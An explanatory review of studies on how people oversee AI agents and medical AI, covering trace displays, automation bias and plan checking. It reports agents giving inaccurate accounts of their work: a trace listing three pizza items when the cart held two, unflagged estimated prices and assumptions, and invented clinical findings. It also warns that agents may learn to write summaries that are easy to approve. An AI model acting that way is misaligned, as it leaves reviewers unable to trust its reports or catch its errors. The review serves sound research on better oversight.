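Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, has an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts, and must approve any action that can't be undone. Users also get a trace that shows the planned steps, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how well people can find errors using such a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

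In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard trace. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

The aquarium errors were small decisions that changed the answer. Six times, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated it, and only three participants noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

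Participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to pick up again after doing something else. It could also be wrong. In the one failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Reading the trace more carefully would not have exposed the error, because the only evidence was in the cart.

### Three shorter displays

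For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of the trace. Participants saw a finished answer to a research question alongside one of the summaries and judged whether the answer was correct. They always had access to the full trace.

| Design | Content | Wrong answers recognized | Right answers accepted | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
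| Citation | A short written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took the longest, partly because participants using it went back to the full trace more often. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments. Each design had its own questions, so easier questions could explain some of the difference.

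Participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had gone about the task sensibly; one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The aquarium task shows why a reasonable process is a poor test of the answer. The agent followed the right procedure, which was to find the prices of a pass and a ticket, multiply by four visits and subtract, but one step failed. A flowchart of the procedure would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or estimated it.

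A view of the process can still reveal that the agent skipped a step. One participant rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, as the question required. People felt lost without this context, and one said that the specification's context was "very torn apart". Participants also disagreed about what helped. On average they preferred the specification, but those asked which display would best support checking ranked the original trace highest, even though they liked it least.

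### Faster, and more confident about missed errors

The final interface combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant screenshot and text, with the important part highlighted. In the third study, 12 new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

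Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

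Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The gain in speed is plausible but unproven.

Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected fewer right answers, not because they caught more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, and that they rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new interface.

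The change in confidence may matter more. With the original trace, participants were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64 on average) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). A supervisor could have found many of the missed errors by rechecking the approvals people felt least sure about. With the new interface, confidence averaged 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so rechecking the least confident approvals would no longer work. These figures come from only 11 missed errors per display, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

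Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks misled reviewers. The researchers filled in the marks by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green mark. A safer design would leave the mark grey until something other than the agent's report confirmed that the requirement was met.

The experiment may also understate what the interface can do. Participants had a browser, and many did the task themselves, which could have evened out the results. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday use. Participants often checked the part with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, when the error was somewhere else. Some also said they could verify the facts the agent had found but not whether its search had been thorough.

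### Can software list the assumptions?

A working product would need software to write the list of assumptions, and current models miss many of them. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models records of real coding sessions, cut off before the user objected to something the agent had decided alone, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The models had to name the decision that needed checking, and their scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1.

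Seven of the eight models scored higher, by up to 0.10, when each action in the record was grouped with the request behind it and the agent's response. No model scored above 0.52, so a short list of assumptions is weak evidence that the agent made few. Two participants in the third Magentic-UI study worried that a short list meant something was missing.

### A traffic light for each case

Agents often overstate their certainty, but showing a reviewer some measure of confidence can still help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had been trained to use AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the advice for three cases.

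Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical benchmarks, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a numeric rating with a coloured light for each case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

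- red if it was below ChatGPT's general accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%.

If ChatGPT's general accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would turn the light red because their average, 80%, is lower. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% would turn it orange, since one rating below 100% is enough to prevent a green light.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses considered, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The score therefore measures reasoning, and the gain can't be read as a 7.6-point rise in the catch rate.

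The general accuracy figure and the coloured light always appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The trial also used planted errors, which a model may flag more easily than mistakes a similar model made by itself. When the coding agents in Kaddour's study agreed in advance about whether a task would succeed, they were usually all wrong. A team that wants to copy this design should first check that the light turns red on its agent's real mistakes.

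### Reasons and alternatives

Studies of AI advice have found mixed results for explanations, and the format of the explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

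| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed | Right diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly above zero (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points better than those who saw the list.

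Showing radiologists GPT-4's reasoning probably had some benefit, but it may have mostly helped them accept correct diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. That may be true compared with the list, but the figures give little support for it compared with a bare diagnosis, because radiologists followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses in both groups. The reasoning group received better advice, and followed right advice somewhat more often. On the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. However, a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured showing the reasoning.

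The result for the list of alternatives is more surprising. When the first entry was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still accepted that entry most of the time, even though considering several diagnoses is standard medical practice and is supposed to prevent hasty conclusions. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop thinking of others. If so, asking a reviewer for an alternative would be better than supplying a list. GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists, and it is now an old model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current models.

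### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Doctors' checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" are examples. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs with AI advice. In one, people made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

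The 199 participants were members of the public recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

| | No AI | Advice with an explanation | Advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
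| Wrong advice followed | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the damage from wrong advice, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. It also didn't raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, correct choices fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer committing first over a simple delay.

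Like rejecting proposals more readily, this trade is worthwhile when wrong actions are especially harmful. A 30-second wait also adds 20 minutes of review time to a day with 40 proposals. Having the reviewer commit to a diagnosis first can add far more time, because the reviewer has to do part of the agent's job. In the first worked example, doubling the cost of each review would be worthwhile if it raised the catch rate by more than five percentage points without increasing false rejections.

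However, a reviewer who commits to a wrong diagnosis before seeing the agent's may hold on to it even when the agent is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians most before they had formed a hypothesis, and barely helped afterwards. Asking for the reviewer's diagnosis first therefore seems best suited to proposals whose failure would do serious harm, and to reviewers who could make the diagnosis themselves.

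Forcing questions can also be about the plan rather than the answer, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted error such as a missing step. After rating the work, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps. A second had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

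People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered "what if" questions, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions. But the assumptions group's rate of accepting faulty work did not differ significantly from that of the group given no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly that the group with no questions had. The questions did not make the work feel more demanding, but the experiment does not show that asking them is better than asking none. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing which questions to ask.

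### The agent's account and independent evidence

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that improving such displays will not be enough while they are built around the agent. They write that current systems "surface their own processing on their own terms". A reviewer gets large quantities of the agent's plans, reasoning and summaries, and has to judge its work largely from its own account. Agents can misreport what a tool returned, and their stated reasons may not be what drove their actions. Mitchell and colleagues want designs to start from what the reviewer needs to see into the process independently.

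They add that the problem can grow with use. People who delegate work get less practice at it and become worse at judging it. Tired reviewers then approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, simple summaries that are easy to approve, whether or not the work is sound.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and fuller logs would help but would not be enough, because people rarely study explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no display cures the fatigue of a long session. They therefore also propose breaks, regular practice without AI, and keeping reviewers separate from those who benefit from an approval. For the screen itself, they propose recording the reviewer's own view first, asking questions such as what evidence would change their mind, and requiring explicit verification before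 a consequential step.

The Magentic-UI results fit the argument well. Check marks that repeated the agent's claims did not change the share of errors people caught, and made them more confident in the ones they missed. The physicians' traffic light also fits, since two of the three models behind it had not written the advice. But neither experiment compared the same display with and without independent evidence, so this support is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment, and the studies of cognitive forcing show that some of the remedies they propose have modest or uncertain effects.

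The agent's account is also useful to the reviewer. Radiologists did best when they could read the model's reasoning, and Magentic-UI's users struggled when a display kept them from seeing the agent's steps. The account can show what the agent was trying to do and which steps it left out, but the reviewer needs to see the result itself to confirm that a step succeeded.

Some of this evidence is easy to supply. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summary against the raw log of its actions. Software could do this before a person sees either. A log can be wrong too, so the software should also check the state of the system wherever possible. In the pizza order, a program that counted the items in the cart would have found two, not the three in the log.

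## How do physicians review an AI's diagnosis and treatment plan?

Physicians routinely approve plans made by trainees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and Google has tested having them do the same for an AI that interviews patients. In simulated consultations, physicians accepted nearly all of the AI's proposals, but their edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better. In experiments that deliberately included errors, many physicians followed wrong advice, even after training in the use of AI. There is less evidence from real patients, because the one clinic study of Google's system did not ask physicians to approve its treatment plans.

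### An interview without a diagnosis

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) presents a version called g-AMIE, or "guardrailed" AMIE, which must not tell patients what is wrong or what to do until a physician has approved the advice. This restriction exists partly because diagnosing and treating individual patients are regulated activities, so a licensed professional has to approve the result first (Google Research, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*).

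A consultation has five steps:

1. g-AMIE asks the patient by text chat about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history.
2. When it has enough information for a list of possible diagnoses, it asks further questions to distinguish between them.
3. It summarizes the conversation, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. It writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
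5. A primary care physician reads everything, edits any part of the note or message, and either authorizes the message or requests a follow-up consultation with the patient.

The note uses a standard medical format called SOAP, which has four sections: subjective (the patient's account), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the diagnosis) and plan (the proposed action). Physicians review the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on a screen that Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit. Ten physicians helped design it. They asked for the transcript so that they could check the note against what the patient had said.

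The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview. Some other medical chatbots need much closer supervision. For example, a general practitioner has to rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, within 15 minutes. Reviewing the whole case after the interview takes less coordination, but the physician can't stop a bad reply from reaching the patient.

A second AI agent reads each of g-AMIE's replies before it is sent and rewrites any that contain advice about the patient's own case. It has up to three attempts. Any advice it misses reaches the patient without a physician's approval. An evaluator judged that g-AMIE had avoided such advice in 90% of test consultations, and that none of the remaining 10% definitely contained it. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Such advice is hard to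 identify consistently. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed 80% of the time.

### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scripted cases. Each actor went through the same case three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians followed a rule against giving advice and wrote a note and a message. One of 20 more experienced physicians then reviewed each note and message without knowing their source. The researchers told these reviewers to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. A separate panel of 19 physicians, who had the correct answers, rated the work before and after review.

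| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Share of the correct next steps in the plan | 38.5% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan | 50.0% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
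| Panel rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

g-AMIE did best on most measures, but this is not a fair test of the clinicians. They had no training in this unusual way of working, which suits an AI better than a physician used to discussing a diagnosis with the patient. Vedadi and colleagues included them to put g-AMIE's results in context and warn against using the figures to judge ordinary practice.

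All three groups did much worse on the plan than on the diagnosis. g-AMIE's plans contained fewer than two fifths of the next steps that the case writers considered correct, even though its first diagnosis was right in four out of five cases.

### What the edits changed

Reviewers often made edits. In half of the g-AMIE cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan, but in 55% they saw no such reason to change the message to the patient. They accepted 56 of the 60 messages in some form. A hospital manager could easily conclude from these figures that the proposals were good and the reviewers careful.

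The panel judged that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 cases and made it worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 20. In the treatment plans, reviewers tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but weaken the choice of tests, though g-AMIE had usually chosen tests well. The panel judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in 50% of cases. In 43.3% it thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% it thought there was too little information to decide.

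This may be partly because g-AMIE's diagnoses were better than the clinicians' to begin with, which left less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. The result also fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding across many tasks that adding a person usually lowers performance when the AI is better than the person.

But these ratings poorly capture the purpose of some edits. Reviewers often added advice about when to seek urgent care, or cut g-AMIE's long justifications for its diagnoses. A physician could reasonably make either change without expecting the diagnosis to improve. Reviewers and panel members may also have had different readers in mind, since a note can serve the patient, the next clinician or the billing department.

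Reviewers seem to have been better at correcting invented or misremembered details, which appeared at a rate of 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the early-career physicians, and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes, but they base this on reading examples and give no count. The finding is plausible because the transcript was on the same screen, so reviewers could find a missing symptom by comparing two documents, whereas improving a diagnosis requires better medical judgment than the AI's.

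The study does not report what share of the AI's errors physicians caught. No one planted errors, and the acceptance figures don't show how many accepted proposals were wrong.

### The time a review takes

Physicians took about 60% as long to review a g-AMIE case as a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saving of about 40% is useful, but it comes from comparing two separate studies. It could also be smaller for ordinary visits, because typed consultations may take longer than spoken ones.

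Reviewers spent some of their time shortening the text. g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians' and took slightly longer to review. Reviewers rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of cases, but interviews with seven of them confirmed that reading and editing took a lot of effort. Asking the agent for a shorter note would be easy to try, but the note would still need to include what the reviewer needs to find a mistake.

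### The errors that cardiologists noticed

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AMIE as an adviser to cardiologists, using the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each case. One of them, chosen at random, could read AMIE's assessment and question it in a chat. Both cardiologists could see the original scans and recordings, while AMIE had only the written reports. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

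| | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment preferred overall | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The specialists preferred the assisted cardiologists' choice of tests and management plans, but had no clear preference on the diagnosis. This result is more favourable than g-AMIE's, and the arrangement was different. The cardiologists wrote their own assessments, using AMIE's as one source, rather than approving a finished proposal.

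The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination, a statement that AMIE had made up, in 6.5% of cases (7 of 107). This figure counts only the hallucinations they noticed, so the true rate may be higher. O'Sullivan and colleagues write that cardiologists "most often identified" hallucinations, but they do not report how many the cardiologists missed. The specialists did not find significantly more unwarranted content in the assisted assessments, which gives the claim some indirect support. However, 14 of those assessments contained a clinically significant error, and the published results do not show how many of these errors came from AMIE.

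In one case, AMIE described abnormal muscle ridges in the heart's left ventricle that none of the reports mentioned. It withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. In another, two tests gave different values for how well the heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one must be wrong. Both values were right because the patient had received treatment between the tests, but AMIE did not have the dates. The cardiologist found the explanation in the patient's chart, so asking AMIE to recheck its reasoning might not have helped.

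### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

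| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The figures probably exaggerate the effect in daily work, because the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers. But rarer errors might make radiologists less watchful, as happens in other visual searches.

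A newer experiment with trainee radiologists also found that experience helped. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents chose the right management for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when a language model's cancer risk estimate was correct, and for 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among residents early in their training and stayed stable among advanced residents.

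Training in the use of AI is another possible safeguard. Before their trial of traffic-light confidence signals, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians with such training in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received error-free advice. The other half received advice with significant errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

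| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

As in the traffic-light trial, the reasoning score is not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Both averages for the group with errors also include three cases with sound advice. If these physicians matched the other group's average on those three cases, they scored only about 62% on the three cases with faulty advice, for both reasoning and first choice. The effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger still, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

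The trial compared faulty advice with error-free advice. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better with no advice than with advice that is sometimes wrong. The physicians' training did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

A different trial, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, did include physicians without AI. According to Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which is no clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may therefore lose much of the benefit of good advice as well as suffer from bad advice, though the trial didn't test why.

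Physicians' confidence does not reliably show whether they have accepted a mistake, as with the programmers who overlooked silent faults. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a support system suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the system than without it, but their confidence did not track whether its suggestions were right.

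### Missed findings and easy checks

An AI can also mislead a physician by failing to mention something. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez's review describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a reviewer may treat the absence of a prompt as evidence that there is no cancer. A treatment plan that leaves out a necessary test could similarly lead a physician to overlook it.

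Despite the results of these experiments, AI can improve physicians' performance overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of two readers. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so it did not lead to more missed cancers. The benefit of the real AI's correct prompts evidently outweighed the harm from its mistakes.

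Sánchez suggests that AI helps in screening but did not help in Goh's trial because screening results are easier to check. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked area of an image, but a physician checking a written diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the g-AMIE results, in which reviewers corrected details they could look up in the transcript but seldom improved the diagnosis.

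In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the AI with a senior colleague would therefore not remove the need for independent evidence.

### One hundred patients in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of AMIE with real patients in a clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Staff had screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses and warned them to discuss these with their clinician.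 The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

A supervising physician watched each chat live through a shared screen and had to interrupt if anyone was at risk of harm, if the conversation made the patient very distressed, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the chats met these conditions, but supervisors spoke to patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

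Brodeur and colleagues analysed the 98 patients who also attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, physicians used the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 90% of cases. It was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and first in 56%. But for 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, often because the problem needed no further investigation.

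AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers stored without showing it to the patient or the clinician, though patients who asked could hear about next steps to discuss at the appointment. Physicians later compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' plans without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. It probably helped that the clinicians had met the patients and knew what the practice could offer.

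The study therefore shows that AMIE could interview selected patients safely under close supervision. It does not test whether clinicians can review a treatment plan before it takes effect, because they never saw one from AMIE. It also does not show what would happen without the constant attention of a live supervisor, which g-AMIE's arrangement is meant to make unnecessary.

Clinicians working under ordinary conditions returned surveys for 60 of the appointments. In 16 of these (27%), they said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. No approval step required them to read either one. A required signature would make sure that someone opened the document, but a clinician with no time to read it could still sign.

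Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports that a larger test, a nationwide randomized study with the American healthcare provider Included Health, is under way.

### What a reviewer cannot check without the patient

A physician who reviews a case from documents can check whether the note agrees with the transcript, but not whether the transcript gives a full picture of the patient. g-AMIE's reviewers had no physical examination findings, and the patients themselves supplied the measurements in the note. The reviewers also couldn't see answers to questions that g-AMIE hadn't asked. In the simulation, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that the case writers had listed. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them either, but a reviewer has to think of a question to notice that its answer is missing.

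*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem through the discharge of newborns from hospital. The researchers analysed 64 public Reddit discussions, mostly from nursing and medical forums. Some were about discharge and others about AI-written medical documents, but none involved an AI-written discharge document for a newborn. The researchers also could not verify what people wrote. The study therefore helps identify what such a document might leave out, but it cannot show how often this happens.

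The discussions suggest that much of what staff know about whether a baby is ready to go home may never reach the final document:

| What the reviewer needs to know | Why the document may not show it |
|---|---|
| Whether the baby is feeding well enough | Nurses judge this by watching the baby over several days |
| Whether the parents can provide the care | Nurses learn this by teaching and talking with them |
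| Whether the home is safe | The baby can meet every medical criterion and still have no safe home |
| Why a clinician chose a treatment | The record may list the medicine without the reason |

In one discussion, a doctor had proposed removing a baby's feeding tube, and the nurses successfully argued for waiting another day. In another, a clinician had received an AI-written discharge summary for a patient arriving from a different hospital. The summary was well written and listed the medicines the patient had started, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anti-seizure drug, or mention whether the patient had had a seizure.

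Atiku and colleagues combine the two cases and imagine an AI writing a newborn's discharge summary from notes that leave out why the nurses wanted to keep the tube. The summary could match the notes perfectly, so a reviewer who compared the two would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to speak to the nurses or the parents to discover the omission.

The same applies to links from a summary to its sources, which can only lead to something that somebody wrote down. Several clinicians in the discussions found such links valuable, and one who always read the AI's summary and added what was missing estimated that it had at least halved the time needed. Others expected managers to use any time saved to give them more patients, which would leave less time to find out what the documents omit, but the study has no evidence that this has happened.

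Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. In a case described in one discussion, nurses refused to sign a baby's discharge papers because they considered the discharge unsafe. Another department approved it, a manager completed the paperwork, and the baby went home. At a different hospital, a senior physician had to see every patient immediately before discharge, so a nurse practitioner could always raise a concern with someone who could stop the discharge.

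Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases in which someone is responsible for checking an AI's work but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly. Whether this happens depends on the reviewer and the task. A physician may be able to approve a repeat prescription from the medical record alone, but may need more than the record to judge whether a baby is ready to go home.

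g-AMIE's reviewers could refuse to send a message and ask for a follow-up consultation, and they did so in 4 of 60 cases. In interviews, they said that they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. With only those two choices, a physician who has one unanswered question must either approve the advice without the answer or arrange another consultation. A quick way to put that question to the patient would give the reviewer information that neither the transcript nor the AI's note contains.

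## How do people check plans proposed by AI?

A program can check every step of a plan against written rules, but people have to find what the rules omit, and experiments suggest that they often fail. Members of the public trusted most of the flawed plans they saw, and their edits made some good plans worse. A computer's early suggestion also affected which routes airline pilots chose, despite their expertise. Few studies have tested experts such as pilots and air traffic controllers with current AI agents.

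### What makes a plan checkable

Before a program can check a plan, someone has to specify four things:

- the starting state, such as where a vehicle is and how much fuel it has
- the possible actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes)
- any constraints that must hold throughout
- the goal.

The program then applies the actions to the starting state one at a time. It rejects the plan if a precondition fails, if the plan breaks a constraint, or if the final state does not meet the goal.

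Suppose an agent plans deliveries to a clinic, a pharmacy and a school. An electric van leaves the depot at 15:00 with a range of 100 km. Driving a leg requires enough remaining range to cover it, and uses up that much. The agent proposes legs of 40, 45 and 30 km:

| Leg | Range needed | Range left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to clinic | 40 km | 100 km | Passes |
| Clinic to pharmacy | 45 km | 60 km | Passes |
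| Pharmacy to school | 30 km | 15 km | Fails |

The program rejects the plan and identifies the leg that fails. A person could also see that the legs add up to 115 km, but the check would be much harder with five vans and 80 stops.

The agent then proposes going to the pharmacy, the school and finally the clinic, with legs of 35, 30 and 25 km. The total is 90 km, so the program accepts the plan. At an average of 40 km/h, however, the van would reach the clinic at 17:15, and the clinic closes at 17:00. The program misses this because nobody encoded the opening hours. Nobody included the return to the depot in the goal either, so the program would also accept a plan that left the van with 10 km of range, too little to get back.

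The van would have reached the clinic at 16:00 under the rejected plan, so the correction made it late. A reviewer should therefore check a corrected plan from the beginning, not just the part that failed before.

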